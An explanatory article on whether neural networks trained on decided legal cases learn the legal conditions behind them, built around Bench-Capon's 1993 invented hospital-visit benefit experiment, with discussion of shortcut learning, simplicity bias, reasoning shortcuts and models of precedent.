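# Do neural networks trained on legal case outcomes learn the legal conditions behind them?

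## Legal rules, decided cases and networks that learn from them

Neural networks can learn to predict the outcomes of legal cases by training on decided cases. Since the early 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have studied whether such networks also learn the legal conditions behind those decisions. Their standard example is an experiment with an invented welfare benefit, open only to people of pensionable age. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Trevor Bench-Capon (1993) trained several networks on decided claims for this benefit. The most accurate network got 99.25% of new claims right, yet the claimant's age made almost no difference to its output, so it would have awarded the benefit to a small child who met the other requirements.

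A legal rule attaches a consequence to one or more conditions. In the simplest picture, an official applies the rule by deduction. If everyone who meets the conditions is entitled, and a claimant meets them, then that claimant is entitled. A network receives a case as a set of facts, given as a list of values or as text. The outcome is the decision attached to those facts, such as entitled or not entitled. The official starts from the conditions and works towards the outcome, whereas the network is trained only on cases and their outcomes, without being given the rule that links them.

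### How a network learns from decided cases

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks* (Hunter, 1996) illustrates this with a single unit that predicts bail decisions. Its two inputs are whether the crime involved violence (weight 0.75) and whether the defendant has prior convictions (weight 0.65), each entered as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The threshold is 1. For a defendant with prior convictions who is charged with a violent crime, the sum is 0.75 + 0.65 = 1.4, so the unit fires, which means no bail. If the crime did not involve violence, the sum for the same defendant is only 0.65, so the unit does not fire and the prediction is bail.

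Larger networks arrange their units in layers. The input layer receives the facts, one or more hidden layers combine them into intermediate signals, and the output layer gives the answer. The smallest of Bench-Capon's networks had 64 inputs, 12 hidden units and one output unit. Every unit had a link to every unit in the next layer, which makes 780 weights. Units in such networks usually respond gradually, rather than jumping from 0 to 1 as in Hunter's example, so the output can be any number between 0 and 1. An output near 1 means entitled, and one near 0 means not entitled.

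The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. For each case, the training program compares the network's output with the recorded outcome, then uses back-propagation to adjust the weights slightly, working back from the output layer towards the inputs to reduce the error. The program repeats this for the whole set of cases, typically thousands of times according to Hunter, until the remaining error is small. The size of each correction depends on the gap between the output and the recorded outcome, so once the outputs are right, the weights barely change, whichever facts the network is relying on.

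A network with enough weights might memorise its training cases, which would not help it decide new claims. Developers therefore test networks on cases not used in training. Bench-Capon trained a network on 2,400 claims and tested it on 2,000 others, which the same program had generated from a different random starting point. The network scored 99.25% on these new claims, so memorisation does not explain its accuracy.

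### An invented benefit with six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Bench-Capon made it up on purpose. In a real and poorly understood area of law, nobody could check a network's rationale, meaning whatever its outputs in fact depend on, against an agreed answer. Here the answer is known, because the rule generated the outcomes. A claimant must satisfy six conditions:

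1. She has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. She has paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. She is married to the patient.
4. She is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. Her capital does not exceed £3,000.
6. She lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and 50 miles or more from it if the patient is an out-patient.

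In logical notation, where ⇔ stands for "if and only if", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule looks like this:

```
Entitled ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4 ∧ C5 ∧ C6

C1 ⇔ (female ∧ age ≥ 60) ∨ (male ∧ age ≥ 65)
C2 ⇔ at least four of Con1, Con2, Con3, Con4, Con5
C3 ⇔ spouse
C4 ⇔ ¬absent
C5 ⇔ capital ≤ 3000
C6 ⇔ (in-patient ∧ distance < 50) ∨ (out-patient ∧ distance ≥ 50)
```

The formula follows Steging, Renooij and Verheij, who repeated the 1993 experiment with newer software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021). Their version of C5 excludes a claimant with exactly £3,000, whom the original wording allows.

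A claimant must meet all six conditions to get the benefit, so failing any one is enough for a refusal. A woman of 62 who lives in Britain, with four paid years, £2,000 in the bank and a husband who is an in-patient 30 miles away, meets all six. A man with otherwise identical facts would be refused because he is three years too young. The woman would also be refused if the hospital discharged her husband and treated him as an out-patient.

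Bench-Capon chose the conditions to represent different types that occur in real legislation. Marriage and absence are yes-or-no facts. Capital is a threshold on a single number. The contributions condition is a count, met by contributions in any four of the five years. In the other two conditions, the effect of one fact depends on another. Sex matters only for claimants aged 60 to 64, since everyone younger fails the condition and everyone older passes. Living 30 miles away counts in favour of an in-patient's wife but against an out-patient's, so distance alone reveals almost nothing about the outcome. A later description of the same data, *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, lists the conditions in order of expected difficulty for a network: marriage, absence, capital, contributions, age with sex, and distance with patient type.

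The distance condition comes last because a single unit of Hunter's sort cannot represent it. If 0 stands for an in-patient and 1 for an out-patient, and 0 for near and 1 for far, the unit must fire when the two inputs match and stay off when they differ. It has weights *a* and *b* and fires when the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold *t*. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0, so *t* must be negative. Staying off in the two mixed cases requires that neither *a* nor *b* exceed *t*, so *a* + *b* is at most 2*t*, which is below *t* because *t* is negative. But firing when both inputs are 1 requires *a* + *b* to be above *t*, so no choice of weights works.

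Computer scientists call this the XOR problem, short for "exclusive or". Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, notes that networks with three or more layers can solve it. One hidden unit can respond to near in-patients and a second to distant out-patients, and the output unit then fires if either does. So a network with a hidden layer can represent even the sixth condition, but training may not produce the right weights.

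Twelve facts determine whether each claimant meets all six conditions: age, sex, five contribution years, marriage, absence, capital, patient type and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features, numbers with no bearing on the outcome, for a total of 64 inputs. He did this because someone who does not know the law in an area also does not know which facts matter, and feeding in everything available takes the least skill.

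### Open texture and the appeal of learning from cases

The benefit's rule fits on seven lines, so nobody needs a network to apply it. The benefit stands in for areas of law where no one can write the rules down, a difficulty usually called open texture.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945, as Thornton recounts in *Closing In on Open Texture* (2023), while attacking the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if observation can verify it. Everyone can tell a cat from a dog. But if a creature that passed every test for being a cat grew to a gigantic size, we could not tell from our concept of a cat whether it was still one, because nobody foresaw the question. "Cat" was not vague beforehand, so Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness and called it "something like possibility of vagueness".

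The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart took over the phrase "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but there are reasons for and against applying it to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that every rule has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, and he called the penumbra open texture. Thornton argues that Hart's open texture differs from Waismann's and is much closer to plain vagueness. Schauer (2008) recalls in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a famous 1958 debate, denied that a rule's wording could ever settle a case by itself, even in the clear core.

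Builders of legal software were thinking about a problem close to Hart's. Aikenhead gives the example of a statute in Victoria, Australia, that makes it an offence to carry, away from home, any article for use in a burglary. It is unclear whether a tool box counts, since everything in it could be used for burglary but also has an honest use. Aikenhead says lawyers resolve such questions by analogy with earlier cases, which a program made of explicit rules cannot easily do. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, one early program turned the British Nationality Act into logic but left the user to confirm whether vague terms such as "good character" applied. Other builders wrote down experts' judgements or modelled arguments from precedent. Bench-Capon complained that all of these methods depended on an expert and a great deal of skilled labour.

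Neural networks seemed to let people model an area of law without understanding it, provided there were enough decided cases, at least in the purest version of the idea. According to Aikenhead, early versions of PROLEXS, a system from the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, required a legal expert to assign a weight to each circumstance relevant to an open-textured term and set a threshold for when the term applied. Experts found this hard. The team then trained a network to learn the weights and threshold from cases, and claimed that its weights were more discerning than a human expert's. David Warner, another advocate of networks, went further, arguing that they imitate analogical reasoning because they classify new patterns by their similarity to old ones.

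The hospital benefit is an imperfect test of these hopes. Its conditions are sharply defined, and Bench-Capon conceded that the problem looks open-textured only to someone who does not know them. He also ran versions with blurred boundaries and got broadly the same results. Aikenhead objected that the network had modelled a whole area of law without singling out an open-textured term, and so had demonstrated only classification. This objection weakens the claim that networks can resolve open texture, but it matters less to whether a network recovers the conditions behind a set of outcomes. For that question, a sharply defined rule with a known answer is probably the easier case.

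### Why a correct answer is not enough

A legal decision has to rest on grounds that others can examine, whereas in speech or image recognition, as Bench-Capon observed, a correct answer is justification enough. A claimant who is refused the benefit needs to know which condition she failed, if only to dispute the decision. Steging and colleagues define the rationale of a decision as the knowledge structure that can justify it, such as the rule applied. They cite the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as now giving legal form to the right to an explanation of machine-supported decisions.

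Bench-Capon's *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* criticises programs that predict outcomes from the text of judgments. One program predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and was right 79% of the time. Its explanations were lists of frequent words ordered by weight. One list included "court", "applicant", "January" and "September", which no advocate could use to build an argument. Bench-Capon thinks that citing the number of past cases that support a prediction does not help much either, because it always leaves room for doubt about the case at hand. The past cases may also have been wrongly decided. He cites a British parliamentary report that put the error rate in decisions on one disability benefit at 50%. A network that matched such a record perfectly would repeat its mistakes, and the accuracy score would not reveal them.

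Hunter was less troubled because, he wrote, a commercial developer cares how judges actually decide, not how they should, and judges often leave their real motives unstated. He accepted that networks cannot explain their conclusions and recommended them for work where explanations matter little, such as quickly estimating a client's chances in a bail hearing or a divorce settlement. This is reasonable for a lawyer who only wants to know the odds, but an official who refuses someone money needs reasons for the decision.

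Aikenhead distinguishes explaining a result from justifying it, even when reasons are given. A network or an expert might report that certain factors were present and that they led to the same result in earlier cases. This may be a satisfactory explanation, but whether it also justifies the decision depends on one's theory of law. It does not if past practice alone is not a sufficient reason. The question is simpler for Bench-Capon's benefit, because the statute fixes what counts as a ground. His most accurate network would correctly award the benefit to a woman of 70 with a husband in hospital, but her age would have had almost no effect on the result.

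## What counts as learning the rule, and why outcomes leave it open

Bench-Capon's most accurate network had done more than memorise its training claims, but it had not learned the rule, or it would have refused the small child. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a network that likewise did something between memorising and learning the rule. The researchers trained it to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. Once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell stars from moons by their position rather than their shape.

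Training can therefore produce memorisation, a surface fit or the rule. A network with a surface fit decides new cases of the usual kind correctly, but by a pattern that differs from the legal rule. New test cases from the same source reveal memorisation but not a surface fit. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network could tell the stars from the moons by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and that testing it on any number of similar pictures would not show which method it used. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

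### Four standards for learning a rule

What counts as having learned the rule is partly a matter of choice. Two possible standards concern only the network's decisions. To state them exactly, let X be the set of all possible cases. For a case x, let r(x) be 1 if the legal rule entitles the claimant and 0 otherwise, and let h(x) be the network's decision, coded the same way. Let D be the distribution of cases, meaning how often each kind occurs.

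```
Agreement on ordinary cases:   P[h(x) = r(x)] ≥ 1 − ε   for x drawn from D
Agreement on every case:       h(x) = r(x)              for all x in X
```

Here ε is the acceptable error rate. A test score estimates agreement on ordinary cases, so 99.25% suggests an ε of about 0.0075. Agreement on every case guarantees agreement on ordinary ones, but not the reverse, because D may rarely or never produce the cases on which h and r differ. A surface fit is a network that agrees with r on ordinary cases to within ε, but not on every case.

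"Every case" has to mean every case that the rule settles. In a doubtful case, one in Hart's penumbra, a court must interpret the law to find an outcome, as Thornton explains, so r(x) has no value beforehand. The hospital benefit avoids this difficulty because its conditions are sharp.

A more demanding standard requires the network to have a distinct internal state for each condition, such as a signal that is high when the claimant is of pensionable age and low otherwise. The output must also depend on that state, because a network could contain information about age without that information affecting its decisions. Agreement with the rule on every case does not guarantee such states. A table listing every possible combination of facts with its outcome would always match the rule, but no part of it would represent age.

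One can also require the system to give the condition as a reason, for example by telling a refused claimant that she is too young. This ability is separate from applying the condition, since a system might list all six conditions while deciding on other grounds, or decide correctly and name the wrong condition.

There is a good argument for requiring only that the network agree with the rule on every case. Every claimant would get the right decision. The network would also respond to each condition in the sense that matters to claimants. If a woman becomes entitled on her sixtieth birthday, r changes on that day, so h must change too. We already accept officials' decisions without inspecting their brains. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) conclude something similar in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* about systems that combine a network with explicit logical rules. They argue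 that wrong concepts inside such a system do no harm if users need only accurate decisions that comply with the rules.

One argument for requiring more than correct outcomes is that a claimant needs to know the reasons for a decision. If she were correctly refused but given the wrong ground, she would argue the wrong point on appeal. Another is that the law changes. If Parliament abolished the condition about absence from the United Kingdom, a developer might be able to adjust a network that had a separate state for absence, but would have to rewrite entries throughout the table of outcomes.

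Testing every case is also impractical. If the program allowed a hundred ages, a hundred distances and ten thousand amounts of capital, these and the nine yes-or-no facts would combine in about 51 billion ways. Bench-Capon tested 2,000 claims. Confidence about the rest must come from other evidence, such as well-chosen test cases or knowledge of how the network works. So although agreement on every case is a reasonable minimum for having learned the rule, it is hard to establish from decisions alone.

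### One missing kind of case

Even when a benefit has only two conditions, case outcomes can fail to show which rule a network has learned. For example, the legal rule might require a claimant to be of pensionable age and married to the patient, while an alternative rule requires only the marriage.

| Of pensionable age? | Married to the patient? | Outcome if both conditions count | Outcome if only marriage counts |
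|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Entitled | Entitled |
| Yes | No | Not entitled | Not entitled |
| No | No | Not entitled | Not entitled |
| No | Yes | Not entitled | Entitled |

The two rules disagree only in the last row, where the claimant is married but too young. If the training data contain no such claimant, the marriage condition alone predicts the recorded outcome in every case. A million more cases from the other three rows would not change this. The data may well include young claimants, all of them unsuccessful, so that age is correlated with outcome. But they are all unmarried too, so the marriage condition already accounts for their refusals.

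An ordinary test set from the same source lacks the last row too, so a network that ignored age would score 100%. Only a dedicated test set, in which age alone varies, would show that the network ignores age. If the last row is rare rather than empty, the marriage rule gets only that row's cases wrong, so if they make up one case in 200, it scores 99.5%. Similarly, Bench-Capon found that four of the six conditions accounted for about 99% of cases in his own data.

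The argument extends to any number of conditions. Suppose someone has already identified k yes-or-no conditions and knows that the rule is a conjunction, meaning that a claimant must meet all of its requirements. For each condition, the rule may require that it hold, require that it fail, or ignore it, which gives 3ᵏ candidate rules, or 729 for six conditions. Suppose also that the true rule requires all k conditions to hold.

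- A granted case, in which every condition holds, eliminates each candidate that demands a failure. This leaves 2ᵏ candidates, or 64 for six conditions.
- A single-failure case for a given condition meets all the others and ends in refusal. It eliminates each remaining candidate that ignores the condition, which is half of them.
- After one single-failure case for each of the k conditions, only the true rule is left.

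Seven well-chosen cases are therefore enough to determine a rule with six conditions. But suppose the data contain no case in which one particular condition is the only one that fails. A rule that ignores that condition and requires the other five then fits the data perfectly, however many other cases there are, because it differs from the true rule only on cases of the missing kind.

Seven cases are not enough for a network, because a network can represent many rules besides conjunctions. Six yes-or-no conditions combine in 64 ways, and a large enough network can attach either outcome to each combination. The seven cases determine seven of these outcomes and leave 57 undetermined, so 2⁵⁷ rules (about 144 quadrillion) still fit the data. One of them refuses everybody who fails exactly one condition and pays everybody who fails two. To exclude it, the data must also include people who fail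 more than one condition.

A network also has to learn the conditions themselves, because its input gives the claimant's age in years, not whether the claimant is old enough. If a woman of 20 meets every other condition and is refused, her case shows that age matters, but the threshold could just as well be 40 as 60. To locate it at 60, the network needs examples of unsuccessful claimants just below 60 and successful claimants at 60 who are otherwise alike.

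### What past decisions commit anyone to

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a more general form of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defines "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, even though plus gives 125 for 68 and 57 and quus gives 5.

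Kripke's sceptic also argues that nothing else about the person, including her thoughts and dispositions, settles which operation she meant. The hospital benefit raises a milder difficulty, because the statute fixes the rule and the trained weights fix the network's output for every possible claim. There is therefore a fact about whether the two agree, but the training outcomes do not determine it.

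Lawyers face a version of this problem when they work out what rule a precedent, an earlier decision that binds later courts, establishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses the case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable even though she had no contract with it. The decision might cover beverages, all consumables, all articles for human use, or anything that can cause injury if made negligently. The facts and the outcome fit each of these readings. Lawyers use the court's reasoning to choose between them, but sometimes even that does not settle the question.

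Later courts can also "distinguish" a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ. Suppose a court orders someone who received trust property as a gift, in breach of trust, to give it back. A later court may let another recipient keep such property because she had already used it as security for a loan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later ruling must keep the factors in the earlier one and still support the earlier result, but it may otherwise be narrower. So the same past outcomes fit both a broad rule and a rule with exceptions that no court has yet announced.

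Two formal models of precedent, both due to the philosopher John Horty, make the role of the court's reasons precise. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets them out side by side. Both describe a case by its factors, the legally relevant facts that each favour one party. Let F⁺ be the factors in the precedent that favoured the winner, F⁻ those that favoured the loser, and R the part of F⁺ that the court gave as its reason. G⁺ and G⁻ are the factors on the same two sides in a new case. With a single precedent, the models come down to this:

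```
Result model: the same side must win if   F⁺ ⊆ G⁺   and   G⁻ ⊆ F⁻
Reason model: the same side must win if   R  ⊆ G⁺   and   G⁻ ⊆ F⁻
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". Under the result model, a precedent controls only new cases that are at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. Under the reason model, the new case need only contain the factors the court relied on, provided the other side has no new factors in its favour.

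*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses a trade secrets dispute to show how the reason model and the result model differ. The defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. In the defendant's favour, the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The court found for the plaintiff and gave the deception as its reason. Suppose the next plaintiff was also deceived about information available elsewhere, but had taken no security measures. She must win under the reason model, but the result model leaves the court free to decide either way because her case is weaker than the first plaintiff's in one respect.

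A network trained on facts and outcomes receives F⁺, F⁻ and which side won, but not R, the court's reason. Two courts could decide identical facts the same way for different reasons. Under the reason model, their decisions would then make different law, but the network's training data would be the same for both.

This gap may be narrower than it looks. Mullins shows that the reason model eventually collapses into the result model if later courts may treat facts the first court never mentioned as necessary to its decision. Mullins still defends the reason model by treating such reinterpretation as a constrained kind of overruling and proposing limits on it. But even the result model needs more than a bare record, because someone has to say which facts count and for which side. The result model resembles Arthur Goodhart's theory that a precedent connects its "material facts" with its outcome.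 Lücke considers Goodhart's theory the best available but finds both "material" and "facts" ambiguous.

The result model offers one way to narrow the choice of rules. Liu and colleagues restate it as a constraint on classifiers that adding a factor for the winning side, or removing one against it, must never reverse the outcome. If each condition a claimant meets counts as a factor in her favour, a refusal for failing one condition entails a refusal for anyone who fails that condition and others. Under this constraint, the seven cases that left 57 of the 64 outcomes open settle all of them. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom (2025) draws the same parallel between judges who generalise from precedents and AI systems that generalise from training data. He applies extended versions of the result model to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. But an ordinary network does not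 obey the result model's constraint unless its developer builds it in.

### Whether simplicity picks out the right rule

Training may favour the simpler rules among those that fit the data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that networks generalise well because their weights tend to produce simple functions. If so, a network is unlikely to learn bizarre alternatives such as quus or a rule that pays only those who fail two conditions. But *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) cautions that a bias towards simplicity helps only if the function behind the data is simple in the same sense. When the last row of the two-condition table is missing, the simpler rule ignores age.

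In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues study which rule networks learn when some combinations of inputs never appear in training. They write each rule as a polynomial and measure the rule's complexity by the polynomial's degree. For the two-condition benefit, let *a* be 1 if the claimant is old enough, *m* be 1 if the claimant is married, and the outcome be 1 if the claimant is entitled, with each being −1 otherwise.

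```
Both conditions count:   (−1 + a + m + am) / 2
Only marriage counts:    m
```

The full rule has degree 2 because it contains the product *am*. If no claimant fails only the age condition, every training case satisfies (1 − *a*)(1 + *m*) = 0, which rearranges to *am* = 1 + *m* − *a*. Substituting this into the full rule cancels *a* and leaves *m*. The marriage rule is therefore the lowest-degree fit to the training cases.

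Abbe and colleagues proved that training approaches the lowest-degree fit in several simplified kinds of network. They found the same tendency in experiments with Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In one experiment, the outcome depended on two of 15 inputs, and one combination of their values never occurred in training. The Transformer came very close to the lowest-degree fit. The tendency was weaker in ordinary layered networks, the type Bench-Capon used, so such a network might keep a slight sensitivity to age.

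Complete data do not always remove the problem. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment in which one simple feature predicted the outcome imperfectly, while more complicated features could predict it perfectly. Small networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, but fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. When the researchers removed that feature from the data, the same networks learned the complicated ones and reached 100%.

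*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a contrary result. The rule had 20 conditions, each requiring one input to be 1. Half of the training cases met all of them, and the rest failed exactly one of the first 15. The last five conditions never failed in training, so a rule that ignored them would have fitted the training cases perfectly. Yet the trained Transformer scored 100% on cases that failed one of those five. According to the paper, a Transformer can more easily search the whole input for a 0 than learn to skip the last five places, but this does not hold for ordinary layered networks. The result also depends on all the conditions having the same form, and a search for a 0 would not reveal whether a claimant is too young or lives too far away.

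Whether a rule is simple therefore depends partly on the network. The network of Geirhos and colleagues learned a pattern of positions that has the same XOR form as the benefit's distance condition, and did not use the shapes that a person would have noticed first. Developers can change these biases to some extent. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks where a common type of network is too biased towards simple functions, and improves results by changing how the units respond to their inputs. But a developer needs some idea of the right rule to know which bias to build in.

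### Right outcomes through the wrong conditions

Neuro-symbolic systems contain the rule from the start. A network predicts which concepts apply to an input, and a logical layer applies a fixed rule to those concepts. Developers usually train these systems on outcomes alone because labelling the concepts is expensive. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that outcomes alone are generally not enough to identify the correct concepts, despite what it describes as a loose consensus that the built-in knowledge ensures good concepts.

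Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. They call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the system reaches correct outcomes through wrong concepts. More data would fill the missing row in the two-condition table, but it would not correct this error, because the network already gives the right answer for every combination of pedestrians and lights. Let f\* be the correct assignment of concepts, f the learned one, and β the rule that turns concepts into an outcome.

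```
β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every x   does not imply   f = f*
```

The implication can fail when β gives the same outcome to different combinations of concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) distinguishes such shortcuts from concepts that fit the outcomes less well, a problem that better training or more examples can correct.

Under the benefit's rule, 63 of the 64 combinations of conditions lead to refusal, so many shortcuts could produce the right outcomes. A network might swap its states for marriage and absence, but only the names would be wrong, because each condition would still have its own state. It might also merge them, so that one state indicates when either condition fails and the other always indicates success. Its decisions would then be right in every case, but it would have no separate state for marriage.

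Such errors matter when someone asks for reasons or changes the rule. In Marconato and colleagues' example, the explanation for the car's stop would be a red light when only a pedestrian was ahead. If developers reused the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows crossing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when people were in the road. Similarly, a benefits office that abolished the absence condition could not remove it from the merged state without also removing the marriage condition.

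In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask when a task's constraints leave only one possible assignment of concepts. They prove that deciding this is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. They propose adding constraints until only one assignment remains.

A few labels may be enough to do the same. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) discusses networks trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with a number such as their sum. A network could read every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2 and never be wrong about the sum. One labelled image of each digit is enough to rule out such misreadings. The legal equivalent would be to note, in at least some refusals, which condition the claimant failed.

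## The 1993 experiment with an invented welfare benefit

A network can score well without learning every condition if its training data contain few cases that fail only one condition. Bench-Capon's networks did this, and he could tell which conditions they had missed because he had written the rule himself.

Bench-Capon designed the experiment to test claims that advocates of neural networks were making at the time. Critics had objected that a network gives verdicts without explanations. Advocates replied that a developer could find the rationale by examining the trained weights, or could use the network's internals to construct explicit rules. Bench-Capon asked whether a network could decide cases accurately, whether examining it would reveal an acceptable rationale, and whether rules could be derived from it.

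### How the program generated the claims

Because the benefit was invented, Bench-Capon could create any number of claims with whatever properties he chose. Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng later reused the benefit in *An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain* to test a technique that searches databases for rules.

A computer program generated 2,400 training claims, half of them valid. For a valid claim, it picked random values that satisfied all six conditions. For a refusal, it chose one condition to fail, then filled in the remaining facts at random. It did this 200 times for each condition. A claim generated to fail the marriage condition, for example, might come from an unmarried man of 30 with £8,000 in the bank, who would also fail the age and capital conditions. Every claim also included the 52 noise features.

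*Arguments, rules and cases in law*, which Bench-Capon co-wrote thirty years later, concedes that this method may not produce a realistic mix of claims. The method's advantage is that the same number of refused claims are designed to fail each condition.

Bench-Capon reported results for three networks: one with a single hidden layer of 12 units, one with hidden layers of 24 and 6 units, and one with layers of 24, 10 and 3. Other shapes he tried made little difference. As Steging and colleagues note, the paper omits details such as the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the weights, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

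### High scores and flat curves

All three networks converged, meaning their outputs came close enough to the recorded outcomes on a set number of training claims. On 2,000 new claims, the network with one hidden layer got 99.25% right (15 mistakes), the one with two got 98.90% (22 mistakes), and the one with three got 98.75% (25 mistakes). Bench-Capon thought this performance might be acceptable even in a legal application.

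He then tested how the networks treated age by constructing claims that met every other condition and varying the claimant's age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, once for men and once for women. Plotting a network's output against age gives a response curve. If a network had learned the rule, its curve would stay at 0 until age 60 for women and 65 for men, then jump to 1.

The networks with one and two hidden layers produced almost flat lines close to 1. They classified claimants of nearly any age as entitled, regardless of sex. A network that classifies all 42 combinations of age and sex as entitled is correct for only 17 of them.

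The network with three hidden layers did respond to age and sex, but inaccurately. It accepted claimants who were much too young, and the ages at which it began accepting men and women were about 15 years apart instead of five. This network also had the lowest test score. Bench-Capon concluded that the best-performing network does not necessarily have the soundest rationale. The ranking is weak evidence for this, since the best network made only ten fewer mistakes in 2,000 than the worst, and a different random start might have reversed the order.

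He drew similar curves for distance, one for in-patients and one for out-patients. All three networks produced flat lines close to 1. Under these networks, the wife of an in-patient would have received the benefit even if she lived 90 miles away, although the rule excludes her at that distance.

A unit that responds gradually levels off near 1, so these curves may not show a small downward push from age when five conditions already push the output strongly upwards. Age could still have changed the outcome of a claim that was doubtful on other grounds. But the rule requires refusal whenever the claimant is too young, however strong the rest of the claim, and two of the networks clearly did not refuse such claims.

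### Why four conditions were almost enough

Bench-Capon explained the high scores by counting how many refusals a network could get right if it applied only some of the conditions. A network that applied only the marriage condition would correctly refuse the 200 claimants whom the program generated to fail that condition. The program generated the other 1,000 ineligible claimants to fail different conditions, but about half of them also happened to be unmarried, so the network would correctly refuse them too. In total, it would get about 700 of the 1,200 refusals right.

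With two known conditions, it catches the 400 refusals aimed at them. Of the other 800, half fail the first condition and half of the remainder fail the second, which makes 600 more, for a total of 1,000. In general, a claim aimed at an unknown condition has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of meeting all *k* known conditions and slipping through. The number of refusals that the network gets right is therefore:

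```
200k + (1200 − 200k) × (1 − 1/2ᵏ)
```

The network also correctly approves all 1,200 valid claims, meaning those that meet every condition. The table shows the resulting scores. The last column gives the score on a different set of claims, in which half are again valid and the other half each fail exactly one condition.

| Conditions known | Refusals correct, out of 1,200 | Score on the original kind of claims | Score if each refusal fails one condition |
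|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 1,194 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 100% | 100% |

A network that has learned only four of the conditions thus makes about 25 mistakes in 2,400 claims, close to the error rates Bench-Capon observed. Learning the other two would raise its accuracy by only one percentage point.

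By the same calculation, about 700 of the 1,200 refused claimants in the training data were below pensionable age, and none of the successful ones were. But nearly all of those 700 also failed another condition. Of the 200 refusals designed to fail on age, only about six, or one in 32, would have failed on age alone. Once a network had learned to refuse people for being unmarried, absent, too rich or short of contributions, it was already right about almost every claimant who was too young, and training had little left to correct.

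This explains why a network could ignore two conditions and still score well, but not why it ignored age and distance in particular, since learning any four conditions would have given the same score. It probably ignored these two because they were the hardest to learn; they came last in the order of expected difficulty.

The arithmetic is based on a claimant failing each untargeted condition half the time, which gives an average of 3.5 failed conditions per refusal. Steging and colleagues put the average at 4.1. Some conditions are harder to meet by chance. If a claimant is equally likely to have paid or not paid contributions in each of the five years, she has paid in at least four only 19% of the time. If capital ranges evenly from nothing to £10,000, as in the version by Steging and colleagues, about 70% of claimants have too much. With those figures, only one random claimant in 71 would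 meet all four easier conditions, rather than one in 16. Someone who knew just those four would then score about 99.8%, better than any of the three networks.

### Claims that fail only one condition

Bench-Capon checked his explanation with a second test set, in which every refused claimant failed exactly one condition. Scores dropped sharply, to 72.25% for the network with one hidden layer, 76.67% with two and 74.33% with three. Steging and colleagues call this kind of data type B and the original kind type A.

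The drop supports his explanation, but it is larger than the explanation predicts. A network that had fully learned four conditions would score 83.3% on type B claims if half of them are valid. The actual scores are closer to what a network that had learned three conditions would get. The 1993 paper does not state the proportion of valid claims, but Steging and colleagues made half of the claims valid in their replication and got a very similar drop.

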